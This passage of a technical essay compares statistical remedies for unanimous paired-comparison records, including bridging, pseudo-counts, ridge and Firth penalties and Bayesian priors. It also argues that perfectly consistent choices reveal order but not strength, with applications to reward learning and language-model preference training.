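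|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 6% | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 35% | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 90% | 2.16 | 2.87 | 2.93 |

At 75 and 90 per cent both replacement rules do reasonably well, and dropping is clearly worse at 90. At 99 per cent all three methods fail. With ten judgments, the largest possible gap is 2.94 under the 1/(2n) rule and 3.04 when the analyst adds half to both counts, well short of the true gap of 4.60. If the true probability is exactly 1, the replacement value depends only on how many people the researcher asked. Hautus treats extreme proportions as accidents of sampling, on the grounds that perfect discrimination is unlikely. That is reasonable for detecting a faint tone but not for telling a one-kilogram weight from a ten-kilogram one.

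Tsukida and Gupta tested these repairs on whole scales. They simulated 25 judges comparing every pair of ten options, repeated this 1,000 times, and varied how far apart the options could lie. As the options spread out, least squares became less accurate with both the 1/(2n) replacement and Gulliksen's incomplete-data method. Maximum likelihood did better than either. In a separate simulation with only two options, adding one win to each side did better than the uncorrected formula at every true gap. They suggest adding half a win in practice, but note that no amount is best in general. Such added wins are pseudo-counts and amount to a prior belief about the gap.

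Their printed code for Gulliksen's method omits any cell whose z-value is above 2 or below −2, meaning a proportion above 97.7 or below 2.3 per cent. With 25 judges this removes only unanimous pairs, since 24 out of 25 is 96 per cent. As printed, the code marks those cells as missing on one side of the equations but still adds their z-values, including infinite ones, on the other, so it needs checking before reuse.

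### Bridging the gap with other options

Dropping and replacing use judgments already collected, while bridging requires new ones, between items close enough to be confused. For example, a person who never confuses a one-kilogram weight with a ten-kilogram weight will sometimes confuse two weights that differ by 3 per cent. If the person picks the heavier of these two 75 per cent of the time, the gap between them is 1.10 logits. It takes about 78 steps of 3 per cent to get from one kilogram to ten, so if every step is equally hard, the whole distance is about 86 logits. Comparing the one-kilogram and ten-kilogram weights directly could not give this figure, however many times it was done, because the person would always pick the heavier one.

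R. Duncan Luce made a condition of this kind part of his theory in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). For pairs, Luce's choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model, with odds equal to the ratio of two positive values. If x always beats y, the ratio has to be infinite, so y's value would have to be zero. Echenique and Saito point out in *General Luce Model* (2017) that y could then never be chosen from any set at all. (They instead say that x dominates y, which lets y still win against comparable options.) Luce restricted the ratio scale to imperfect discrimination, meaning sets of options in which every pairwise choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The scale can then extend to a wider set through chains. If A always beats D, but A sometimes loses to B, B to C and C to D, the ratio of A's value to D's is the product of the ratios for those three pairs.

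Two options are *connected* here, as in Kaiser and Serlin's theorem, if a chain of pairs with mixed results joins them. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the idea from pairs to menus of any size, so that each option in the chain shares a menu with the next.

Suppose 100 judges compare A with D and all choose A. The researcher adds two intermediate options, B and C, and asks 100 judges to compare each neighbouring pair.

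| Comparison | Result | Odds | Gap in logits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90–10 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 80–20 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| C over D | 90–10 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| A over D, from the sum | | 324 | 5.78 | 0.53 |

The chain predicts that D will beat A once in 325 comparisons. At that rate, 100 judges would all choose A 73 per cent of the time, so the unanimous direct result is consistent with the chain. Because the errors in the steps add up, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the total is wide, from 4.7 to 6.8 logits, or odds of about 110 to 1 to about 920 to 1. It still puts an upper limit on the odds, which the unanimous result alone could not do.

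If the true odds are 324 to 1, using the same 300 judgments to compare A and D directly would give an approximate standard error of 1.04, about twice that of the chain. There would also be a 40 per cent chance that all 300 judgments favour A, which would make the estimate infinite. By the same variance formula, dividing a fixed number of judgments among three equal steps improves precision only if the whole gap exceeds about 4 logits, which corresponds to a choice probability of 98 per cent, and reduces precision for smaller gaps.

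### What the sum takes for granted

The estimate also depends on the link function, much more than it does for a single moderate pair. On the normal curve, the three steps of 1.28, 0.84 and 1.28 sum to 3.40, which predicts one upset in about 3,000 comparisons, compared with one in 325 on the logistic curve. The 100 direct judgments are not enough to show which is right, because a unanimous result is likely under both curves.

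Summing also assumes that the choice noise is the same at every step, since each gap is measured in units of the noise in that comparison. If B and C are hard to compare and the noise between them is twice as large as elsewhere, their 80–20 result corresponds to a gap of 2.77, and the total is 7.17 instead of 5.78.

A badly chosen bridge can fail completely. Everyone offered £10 or £11 takes the £11. Suppose that half of the same people would prefer a certain bottle of wine to £10, and that 48 per cent would prefer it to £11. The two steps through the wine sum to a gap of 0.08, which predicts that 48 per cent of people would turn down the extra pound. The prediction is wrong because people differ in how much they like wine, and those differences make up most of the noise in both wine comparisons but don't affect a choice between two sums of money. The sum works only if the options differ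 along one dimension and the intermediates lie on it. Compressed versions of the same photograph come close to this. So would £10.50, but it wouldn't help as a bridge because nobody would choose it over £11.

Researchers who measure image quality rely heavily on bridging, partly because they can create intermediate images when they need them. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise comparing images that observers will sometimes confuse. Their unit is the just-objectionable difference (JOD), the gap at which 75 per cent of observers prefer one image to the other. Two JODs correspond to 91 per cent, and they consider estimates beyond that especially unreliable. When the order is obvious in advance, as it is for images compressed by different amounts, they recommend testing only neighbours, which takes 9 pairs for ten images instead of 45. If the order is unknown, a sorting algorithm can pick the pairs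 as the results come in. In their simulations with options one JOD apart, testing only neighbours gave more stable estimates than testing every pair with the same total number of judgments, and was about as accurate. The confidence intervals still widened with distance from the reference image, because errors accumulated along the chain.

Extra links can reduce that accumulation. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, added 15,000 comparisons to TID2013, a collection of more than 3,000 distorted images. The original experiment had compared only versions of the same picture, so the results fell into separate groups with no common scale. The new comparisons, some between different pictures and some with undistorted originals, joined the groups. On a set of 60 compressed videos, comparisons between different scenes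 also narrowed the confidence intervals.

Choosing between two different pictures seems harder than choosing between two versions of the same picture, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested whether the judgments are also noisier. Ten participants judged ten groups of six images, and the model estimated a separate noise level for comparisons across pictures. They found no significant difference in noise, but a test this small could easily have missed one. The researchers defend constant noise mainly as a practical choice, because estimating separate noise levels would take too much data.

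The finished scale for TID2013 covers roughly ten JODs. It is approximately linear in the ratings people gave the same images one at a time, except for a few of the worst images, which it places lower than the ratings do. Taken literally, a gap of ten JODs means observers would prefer the worse image about once in 130 billion comparisons. No experiment could check that figure, so the length of the scale depends on the model being right at every step between the two ends.

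## How penalties and priors choose the number that replaces infinity

Regularization changes the fit itself, while dropping, replacing and bridging change the data before fitting. The analyst adds a penalty, a prior distribution or invented results to the likelihood, so that very large gaps lower the total and the maximum falls at a finite point. This can work even when the data fail Ford's condition. But the estimated gap for a unanimous pair depends heavily on how strongly the analyst regularizes.

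### Invented wins and losses

The simplest version, which Glickman calls pseudo-games, credits every option with δ wins and δ losses against every other option. If i beat j yᵢⱼ times and the model gives i a probability pᵢⱼ of beating j, the log-likelihood becomes

sum over pairs of [(yᵢⱼ + δ) · ln pᵢⱼ + (yⱼᵢ + δ) · ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

The penalized log-likelihood adds δ · ln[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)] to the ordinary log-likelihood for each pair. This term is largest when pᵢⱼ is one half and falls without limit as pᵢⱼ approaches 0 or 1, so it pulls every gap towards zero and keeps it finite. If there is only one pair and A has won all n comparisons, the estimated gap is ln((n + δ)/δ).

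To choose δ, Glickman suggests imagining that A has beaten B once and that nothing else is known about either. If the analyst thinks A should then have a probability q of winning the next game, it follows that

δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1)

A q of 0.99 gives a δ of 1/98, a q of 0.75 gives 0.5, and a q of 2/3 gives 1. The analyst can't determine what q should be from a single game, so they have to rely on experience of similar contests or guess.

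Glickman's other construction adds a phantom player, an imaginary opponent whose strength is fixed at zero. Every real option gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it. These results pull each option's estimated strength towards zero separately, and also set the zero point of the scale. An analyst can fit either construction with ordinary regression software by adding the invented results to the data.

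Pseudo-games have an odd side effect, which is that adding an option nobody has compared can shrink the gap between two others. Suppose A has beaten B 10–0 and δ is 0.5, which puts the gap between them at 3.04 logits. Adding a third option, C, that nobody has compared with either reduces the gap to 2.57, because the pseudo-games give A and B each an even record against C.

The amount of invented data can even change the ranking. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, gives an example with four options. Option 1 beat option 2 by two games to one, option 4 beat option 3 by two games to one, and option 1 won its only game against option 4. Option 2 ranks above option 4 with 0.1 invented wins each way between every pair, but below it with 0.5. To avoid this, Yan invents results only for pairs that met. In this example, the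 ranking then stayed the same for six amounts from 0.001 to 2, but the gap between options 1 and 3 shrank from 7.6 logits to 0.7 as the amount increased.

### Ridge penalties

A ridge penalty subtracts λ times the sum of the squared scale values from the log-likelihood. With two options, the best place for the zero is halfway between them, so a gap of d costs λ(θA² + θB²) = λd²/2. If A has won all n comparisons, the maximum lies where

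n(1 − σ(d)) = λd

The left side is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as the gap widens, and it shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability nears 1. The right side is the rate at which the penalty rises, and it keeps growing, so the two sides must be equal at some finite gap for any positive λ.

Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, point out that ridge estimates are also the most probable scale values if each value has an independent normal prior centred on zero. They write the penalty with λ/2, so their λ is twice Glickman's. In Glickman's notation, the prior for the gap between two options has a standard deviation of 1/√λ. Setting λ to 0.25 therefore means assuming, before seeing any choices, that about two-thirds of gaps are smaller than 2 logits in either direction.

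### Firth's correction

David Firth proposed a different penalty in 1993, originally to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the comparisons determine the scale values. In Bayesian terms, this is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior. For a lone pair the information is np(1 − p), so the penalty is ½ ln[p(1 − p)] plus a constant, which is the same as adding half a win for each option. With more options, the number of added comparisons varies from pair to pair, but they always total one fewer than the number of options.

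Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that Firth's correction always gives finite estimates, provided the comparisons connect all the options. Their example is the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. A standard regression program put the 76ers 19.24 logits below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, those figures show no significant difference between the teams, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games. Firth's correction gives a finite estimate and a usable standard error.

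A given schedule of comparisons can produce only finitely many different records, and each record gives a finite estimate, so there is a largest estimate the method can return. If the true gap is far enough beyond it, the usual confidence interval will miss the true gap whatever the judges choose.

Analysts can also change the strength of the penalty by replacing the half with another number, a. For a single pair, a equals δ. Kosmidis and Firth cite earlier work on rare events that recommended setting a to about 0.1, because this gave less biased predicted probabilities than 0.5.

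### Bayesian priors

A prior can supply a reason for choosing δ, but several priors have some claim to represent ignorance, and they imply different values. For a lone pair, adding δ invented wins to each side corresponds to a beta prior on the probability that A wins. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) lists three standard priors of this kind. The Haldane prior (δ = 0) makes all gaps equally likely, the Jeffreys prior has δ = 0.5, and the Bayes–Laplace prior (δ = 1) makes all probabilities equally likely. For a 10–0 record, the most probable gaps under these priors are infinity, 3.04 and 2.40, respectively.

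Whelan then set four requirements for a fair prior for rating sports teams. Swapping two teams, or swapping wins and losses, should not change the prior. The prior should be a proper probability distribution, and adding a team should not change the prior for the others. Two families meet all four requirements. One consists of identical normal priors, which is ridge again, and the other is equivalent to Glickman's phantom player. Each has one free parameter, which controls how far apart the teams are likely to be, so the requirements do not determine the size of an unbeaten team's lead.

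Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, put gamma priors on the strengths πᵢ instead, with shape a and rate b. Their algorithm repeatedly updates each strength to

πᵢ = (a − 1 + wins of i) / (b + sum over opponents of nᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ))

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. With a = 1 and b = 0 this is maximum likelihood. For a lone pair that finished n–0, the ratio of the strengths settles at (n + a − 1)/(a − 1), so a − 1 does the job of δ and b affects only the overall scale. Yan tried this prior on the four-option example too, and options 2 and 4 changed places between a = 1.5 and a = 2.

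Even after choosing a prior, the analyst has to decide how to summarize the posterior distribution, because different summaries of the same posterior give different gaps. With the Bayes–Laplace prior and a 10–0 record, the most probable value of p is 1, which would make the gap infinite. The most probable value of the gap itself is 2.40, and its average value is 2.93.

A 95 per cent interval shows more clearly which part of the answer comes from the data. It runs from 0.9 to 6.1 logits under the Bayes–Laplace prior and from 1.3 to 9.9 under the Jeffreys prior. The intervals differ mainly at the upper end, because a unanimous record rules out small gaps but not large ones. Rainey (2016) proves a general version of this in the *Technical Appendix* to a paper on separation. Under separation, the far tail of the posterior is proportional to the tail of the prior, so the prior alone determines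 how quickly large values become improbable.

The prior's tails therefore matter. In *Cauchy and other shrinkage priors for logistic regression*, Ghosh reports that under separation, the heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, a common default, may give a posterior mean that is unreasonably large or does not exist. Ghosh suggests a normal prior as a default for such data. Automatic priors also affect the estimates. In *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016), Rainey found that the Jeffreys prior often gave political scientists smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors would.

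### One record, many gaps

The table shows several settings applied to a single pair with a 10–0 record. In the last column, λ = δ/2, so the ridge penalty matches the pseudo-game penalty when the gap is small.

| δ | Implied q | Predicted chance that B wins next time | Gap with pseudo-games (logits) | Gap with matching ridge (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 8.3% | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.5% | 3.04 | 2.65 |
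| 0.1 | 92% | 1.0% | 4.62 | 3.91 |
| 1/98 | 99% | 0.1% | 6.89 | 5.82 |

The predicted chances are for pseudo-games. Firth's correction gives the second row, and its weaker version with a = 0.1 gives the third. The last two columns diverge because the ridge penalty grows with the square of the gap, while the pseudo-game penalty grows roughly linearly once the gap is large.

With more options, the setting matters most for the gaps that would otherwise be infinite. Suppose A beats both B and C 10–0, and B beats C 6–4. Cutting δ from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the gap between B and C only from 0.34 to 0.39, but increases the gap between A and B from 2.89 to 4.44.

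More comparisons don't solve the problem if they all come out the same way. In the next table, δ is fixed at 0.5 and λ at 0.25 while the number of unanimous comparisons rises. The lower bound is the one-sided 95 per cent bound from the raw record.

| Unanimous comparisons | Lower bound | Gap with pseudo-games | Gap with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 3.04 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 3.49 | 5.30 | 4.48 |
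| 1,000 | 5.81 | 7.60 | 6.43 |

The pseudo-game figures are almost the same as those from the 1/(2n) rule. The estimate rises with the number of judgments, n, only because the lower bound does. A Bayesian could reasonably say that it should rise, since a thousand straight wins are better evidence of a large gap than ten. For large n, the pseudo-game gap exceeds the lower bound by about ln(3/δ), which depends only on δ and is 1.8 logits when δ = 0.5.

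A few upsets make the gap much less sensitive to δ. If A wins 990 comparisons and loses 10, the gap is 4.50 logits with δ = 1 and 4.59 with δ = 1/98. Regularization is therefore a good remedy when the record is unanimous by chance and upsets will appear later.

### Two tests on sports results

Linacre (1998), in *Paired Comparison*, rated American college basketball teams early in the season. By 30 November, 87 teams had played 124 games, and 35 of the teams had either won every game or lost every game. By 22 December, they had played 203 games and every team had at least one win and one loss, so no repair was necessary. Linacre rated the teams on the November results with four different repairs and compared these ratings with those from December.

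| Repair applied to the November results | Correlation with December | Spread compared with December |
|---|---|---|
| Move 0.3 of a win, extreme records only | 0.59 | Much wider |
| Move 0.5 of a win, extreme records only | 0.56 | Still much wider |
| Half a win and half a loss against an average team, for every team | 0.67 | Narrower |
| A loss to a team 5 logits above average and a win over one 5 logits below, for every team | 0.71 | Slightly wider |

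Adding the half win and half loss against an average team is equivalent to adding a phantom player with ρ = 0.5. Linacre complained that this pulled the ratings so close together that predicting a winner was nearly a toss-up. The strong and weak imaginary teams did best, but Linacre had chosen their positions using pilot work on college football, and they also agreed with the December ratings. For a single pair with a 10–0 record, adding the average team gives a gap of 3.3 logits, and adding the strong and weak teams gives 4.9.

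These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The December ratings include the November games, so they are not an independent check, and with fewer than five games per team they were also imprecise. Doubling every rating would leave all four correlations unchanged, so they are little help in judging whether the gaps between ratings were the right size. Comparing the spreads is more useful for that, and it shows that the repairs differed widely.

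Glickman's example is the 2025 Major League Baseball season, with 30 teams and 2,430 games. Ordinary maximum likelihood put the Milwaukee Brewers 1.37 logits above the Colorado Rockies, implying that Milwaukee would win 80 per cent of games between them. Glickman tuned ridge, pseudo-games and the phantom player by cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits the model to most of the games and picks the setting that best predicts the rest. The three tuned methods put the gap between 0.82 and 0.91 logits, implying that Milwaukee would win 69 to 71 per cent. The selected ρ of 40 gave each team 80 imaginary games, or 2,400 in total, almost as many as in the real season.

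All the estimates in Glickman's baseball example were finite before he regularized them. The example can therefore show that different penalties agree when tuned on the same games, and that shrinking the gaps can help prediction even when none is infinite. No team was unbeaten, so the example doesn't show how the methods would treat one. The tuned settings also don't carry over to other data. For a single pair with a 10–0 record, the baseball value of δ (1.26) gives a gap of 2.19 logits, while the baseball value of ρ gives 0.40.

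### What a good prior can justify

The best defence of regularization is that a prior can be based on real knowledge. Suppose a laboratory has measured hundreds of similar pairs, all with some upsets, and found that their gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 logits. A ridge penalty with λ = 0.25 expresses that distribution, and 2.65 is then the most probable gap for a new pair that finishes 10–0. This is a legitimate estimate, and much better than infinity. But every new pair with that record would get the same estimate, whether its true gap was 2 or 8, so the laboratory could not use it to tell which of two such pairs had the stronger preference.

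Without such knowledge, analysts can choose the setting by cross-validation, and there is good evidence that this helps prediction. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments with 20, 40 or 60 options, fitted models to the early rounds and predicted the rest. With 20 options and few rounds, maximum likelihood did worse than giving the first-listed option the same 58 per cent chance in every comparison. Firth's correction was usually much better than maximum likelihood. Tuned ridge was best throughout, and did nearly as well when the true strengths had heavier tails than its normal prior.

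Cross-validation needs upsets in the data to tune the penalty. If A has beaten B 10–0 and one of those wins is held out, a larger estimated gap between A and B always predicts it better, so cross-validation always picks the weakest penalty it tests. Glickman warns that highly separated data may not contain enough information to choose a stable setting.

Varin and Firth's faster alternative to cross-validation runs into the same difficulty. It looks at pairs of comparisons that share an option and counts how often that option won both or lost both. If τ is the share of such cases minus the share in which it won one and lost the other, then in their notation

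λ = (1 − 2s)/s, where s = sin(πτ/2)

When every pair meets once and all the results follow a single order, two-thirds of these cases agree, however many options there are. Then τ is one-third, s is one half and λ is zero, so there is no penalty. For small samples, Varin and Firth add one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement per option. With ten options, this raises λ from zero to 0.10.

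A third defence is that the exact gap barely affects predictions. Gaps of 4.62 and 6.89 logits imply that A will win 99.0 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Boonstra and Barbaro, in *Default Priors for the Intercept Parameter in Logistic Regressions*, found something similar with nearly separated data. The choice of prior affected how efficiently they could estimate the coefficients, but made only a modest difference to how well the models distinguished between outcomes in new data.

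This is a fair defence of the predictions, but it undermines the use of the gap as a measure of strength. If two very different gaps predict new choices almost equally well, good predictions are little evidence for either gap. Suppose A beats B 10–0 and, in a separate comparison, C beats D 6–4. Changing δ from 1 to 1/98 increases the first gap from 7 to 17 times the second, but it changes the predicted probability that C beats D by less than two percentage points and the probability that A beats B by about eight.

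## Why a perfectly consistent chooser reveals order but not strength

A person might always choose ten pounds over five, and always choose saving a stranger's life over gaining a penny. Almost anyone would say the second preference is much stronger, but both choice proportions are 1, so the standard formulas put an infinite distance between the options in each pair. Most corrections replace both infinities with the same finite number. A less consistent chooser might take the five pounds once in a hundred offers and the penny once in a million, and those error rates would show the difference in strength.

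Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe the same problem in training language models. In one comparison, the better response corrects an obvious spelling error, and in another, it replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

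The argument runs as follows:

1. An analyst reads strength of preference (how much more someone values one option than another) from choice frequency.
2. Choice frequency depends on λ times the difference in value, where λ is the chooser's steadiness.
3. As λ grows, every choice proportion goes to 0 or 1, unless the two options are equally good.
4. So the steadier the chooser, the less the record distinguishes large differences in value from small ones.

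In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the better option is σ(λ × difference in value), where λ is the chooser's steadiness, the inverse of choice noise. Halving the noise therefore doubles λ. This λ is unrelated to the λ of a ridge penalty. At λ = 0 the chooser picks at random, and as λ grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. The gap on the fitted scale is the product of λ and the difference in value, and choices alone do not reveal the two factors separately.

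### Three options at three levels of steadiness

Suppose a chooser values A 1 unit more than B, and B 3 units more than C. The table shows the results of 20 choices between A and B and 20 between B and C. The records are averages rounded to whole choices, and the 1/(2n) rule determines the gap when all 20 choices in a pair are the same.

| λ | A over B | B over C | Average records | Estimated gaps | Ratio of gaps |
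|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 12–8 and 16–4 | 0.41 and 1.39 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 18–2 and 20–0 | 2.20 and 3.66 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 20–0 and 20–0 | 3.66 and 3.66 | 1.0 |

The true ratio is 3. At λ = 10, both records are unanimous 99.9 per cent of the time, and the rule then gives both pairs the same gap. Comparing A with C would not help, because the chooser would always take A.

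Greater steadiness inflates every estimated gap by the same factor. With unlimited choices, the estimated gaps would be 0.5 and 1.5 at the lowest steadiness, 2 and 6 at the middle one, and 10 and 30 at the highest. The ratio is 3 throughout, so the inflation only changes the unit, like switching from inches to centimetres. This becomes a problem when an analyst compares two choosers. Someone with a λ of 2 and differences in value of 1 and 3 chooses exactly like someone with a λ of 1 and differences of 2 and 6, so their choices can't show which of them cares more.

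The other effect is that the choices reveal less about the ratio itself. By the usual approximate variance formula, bringing the standard error of the ratio down to 5 per cent of its value takes about 5,500 choices per pair at λ = 2. At λ = 10, the chooser would take C over B for the first time after about ten trillion choices, on average. But a very unsteady chooser also reveals little, because every choice is close to a coin toss. At λ = 0.5 the same precision takes about 8,000 choices per pair. The number required is lowest, about 2,700, at a λ of roughly 1.25. The fourth step of the argument is therefore true only above that point, and below it a steadier chooser reveals more about relative strength.

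### Can variability serve as a unit?

In 1951, the psychologist S. S. Stevens criticized using the variability of judgments to equalize the units of a scale, calling it "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". The trick is to move from a scale that records only order to one with meaningful distances by assuming that the trait is normally distributed. An analyst who assumes this can always adjust the units until the distribution looks normal.

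Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote this complaint and reply that data can refute the assumption. Their clearest example is a related method in which judges sort options into ordered categories. An analyst can stretch the scale to make the judgments of any one option normally distributed, but the same stretching must do this for every other option, and often it won't. In paired comparisons, one average and one spread per option must reproduce the whole table of z-values, which is impossible for many tables.

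The method does not require normality either. Adams and Messick discuss a "monotone model", which requires only that a higher choice frequency always goes with a larger difference in value. If the options are suitably spaced, this requirement determines the values, except for the choice of zero and unit. The values agree with those from Thurstone's Case V when both models fit.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can test the assumption, but it doesn't address the suspicion that variability is the wrong thing to measure. A model can fit every frequency even if its unit doesn't correspond to how much anyone cares. The reply also depends on having frequencies between 0 and 1. A perfectly consistent chooser can contradict the monotone model with only three options. Suppose the chooser ranks A above B and B above C, and so always picks A over B and A over C. In the model, equal frequencies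 imply equal differences in value, so B and C must have the same value, and the chooser should pick B over C half the time. In fact, the chooser always picks B.

Under the second premise, as in Case V, noise is the same for every pair. Adams and Messick give an example in which the noise differs. Options p, q and r have average felt values of 1, 2 and 0, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1. Although q is on average twice as far above r as p is, the chooser picks q over r only 74 per cent of the time and p over r 76 per cent of the time, because the felt value of q varies so much. The choice between ten pounds and five involves very little noise because the amounts are easy to read and more money is plainly better, so consistently choosing ten is weak evidence of how much the extra five pounds matters.

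Another reply to Stevens is that noise is part of what strength means, so preferring something strongly is just choosing it reliably. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind for language models, measuring the strength of a model's preferences by the average distance between its fitted choice probabilities and one half. This measure is sensible for predicting choices, but as an account of strength it implies that the person at the start prefers ten pounds to five exactly as strongly as a life to a penny, since both preferences are at the maximum of 0.5. It also implies that tiredness weakens all of a person's preferences if it makes them choose less reliably. And we can't use it to work out how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, which is usually why people want to know how strong a preference is.

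### Options close enough to confuse

The third premise describes a limit that real choosers may never reach. Even a very steady chooser sometimes confuses options that are close enough together, and bridging uses those mistakes. This reply is strong for weights, brightness or image quality, where a perfect record mostly shows that the researcher chose widely spaced pairs.

However, a steadier chooser requires more steps. Two options that produce a 75 per cent choice proportion differ in value by 1.10/λ. The difference of 3 between B and C spans between one and two steps of that size at λ = 0.5, between five and six at λ = 2, and about 27 at λ = 10. With no noise, no two unequal options are close enough in value to produce a 75 per cent proportion.

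Choices between sums of money come close to that limit. Neither an intermediate sum nor a comparison with a bottle of wine could show how strongly people prefer eleven pounds to ten, or ten to five. The reply therefore works only for options that people have trouble telling apart.

### When the choosers are a group

When many people choose once each, a proportion of 1 shows that they agree. A hundred people who slightly prefer tea to coffee, and know that they do, produce the same 100–0 record as a hundred people who can't stand coffee.

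Suppose each person chooses without noise, but the difference in value between two options is normally distributed across people. The share who choose the first option is then Φ(average difference / standard deviation). In one group the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, so 97.7 per cent choose the first option. In another the average is 2 and the standard deviation 4, so only 69.1 per cent do. The average preference is ten times as strong in the second group, but Case V gives the first group a distance four times as long because its members differ less from one another. For a given average difference, similarity among people increases the distance, just as one person's consistency does when choices are noisy.

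Thurstone's 1928 scale of nationality preferences covered nearly six units, and he wrote that a wide range indicates "rather strong and rather uniform national preferences". He thought a group with a range of only three would be more tolerant, and he proposed the scatter of the scale values as an index of tolerance. A wide range is evidence that preferences are uniform, but much weaker evidence that they are strong. In his data, 89.8 per cent of students would rather associate with Americans than with the English, but they might not have minded English company at all.

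A narrow range is just as ambiguous. If half of a group detests the people whom the other half favours, the proportions will be close to 50 per cent, and Thurstone's index will make a bitterly divided group look tolerant. A proportion of 90 per cent could mean that everyone wavers one time in ten or that one person in ten firmly dissents. A single choice from each person can't show which, but asking each person the same question several times would at least separate the two.

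### What noiseless choices reveal about rewards

Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have proved formal versions of the argument. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of an unknown reward function an observer could recover from unlimited comparisons. The reward function gives a number to every step that an agent might take. A judge compares sequences of steps, valuing each sequence by the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted.

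If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known steadiness β, the observer can recover the entire reward function, except the rewards for impossible steps. If the judge always picks the more valuable sequence, the observer recovers less. Depending on the environment, the comparisons determine at best the rewards up to a common multiplier, and at worst only their order and which of them are zero.

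Noiseless comparisons can reveal the ratios between rewards in some environments because the judge compares whole sequences. Someone who takes one large reward over two small ones, but not over three, has shown that the large reward is worth between two and three small ones. A choice between ten pounds and five involves no such combination, so it shows only which amount the person prefers.

Skalse and colleagues warn that the result for noisy choices relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". The result also assumes that the observer knows every choice probability exactly. In the three-option example at λ = 10, the exact probabilities determine the ratio of 3, but nobody could estimate those probabilities from a realistic number of choices.

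Knowing only the order is enough for an agent that can pick its outcome with certainty, but not when outcomes are uncertain. In the three-option example, B is worth 3 more than C and A is worth 4 more than C, so a certain B is better than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 2 more than C on average. If A were instead worth 3 more than B, and B 1 more than C, the gamble would be better, although the order would be the same. Skalse and colleagues also show that noiseless choices between such gambles would supply the missing information, fixing the values of complete sequences up to a common multiplier and an added constant.

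Training a language model raises the same difficulty, because a change that improves some responses can make others worse. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an advantage worth 100, while model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins on two prompts out of three, but model A is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that learns only from judgments of which response is better can always find the most preferred of the available models.

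Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that noisy choices can be far more informative than rational ones, even with only two possible actions. Suppose an observer is considering many hypotheses about someone's rewards, and the first action is better under all of them, but by a different amount under each. A rational person takes the first action whichever hypothesis is true, so the observer learns nothing. A person with Bradley–Terry noise takes it with a different probability under each hypothesis, so an observer who knows that probability can identify the true hypothesis.

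They also simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. After 30 steps of behaviour, an observer who knew a person's bias could learn more from it than from perfect rationality, at the most informative setting of every bias tested except one. The best setting for choice noise was a β of 10, which lies between random choice and perfect rationality. (It isn't comparable with a λ of 10 in the three-option example, since the rewards are in different units.)

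Short-sighted planning, like noise, can help an observer infer a chooser's reward function. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible reward functions, so the observer gained 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to tell them apart. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved more differently from one reward function to another, and the observer gained 0.70 units.

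These gains depend on knowing what kind of mistakes a person makes. When the person had some other bias, an observer who assumed Bradley–Terry noise sometimes reached worse conclusions than if they had ignored the behaviour altogether. In paired comparisons, an analyst who has the right link function but the wrong λ gets only the unit wrong, whereas the wrong link function makes the ratios wrong as well.

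### Language models that rarely waver

Language models are a good test of the argument, partly because researchers can adjust how consistently the models choose. When a model answers "A" or "B", the logit of its choice probability is the difference between its internal scores for the two answers, divided by a setting called the temperature. Halving the temperature therefore doubles λ.

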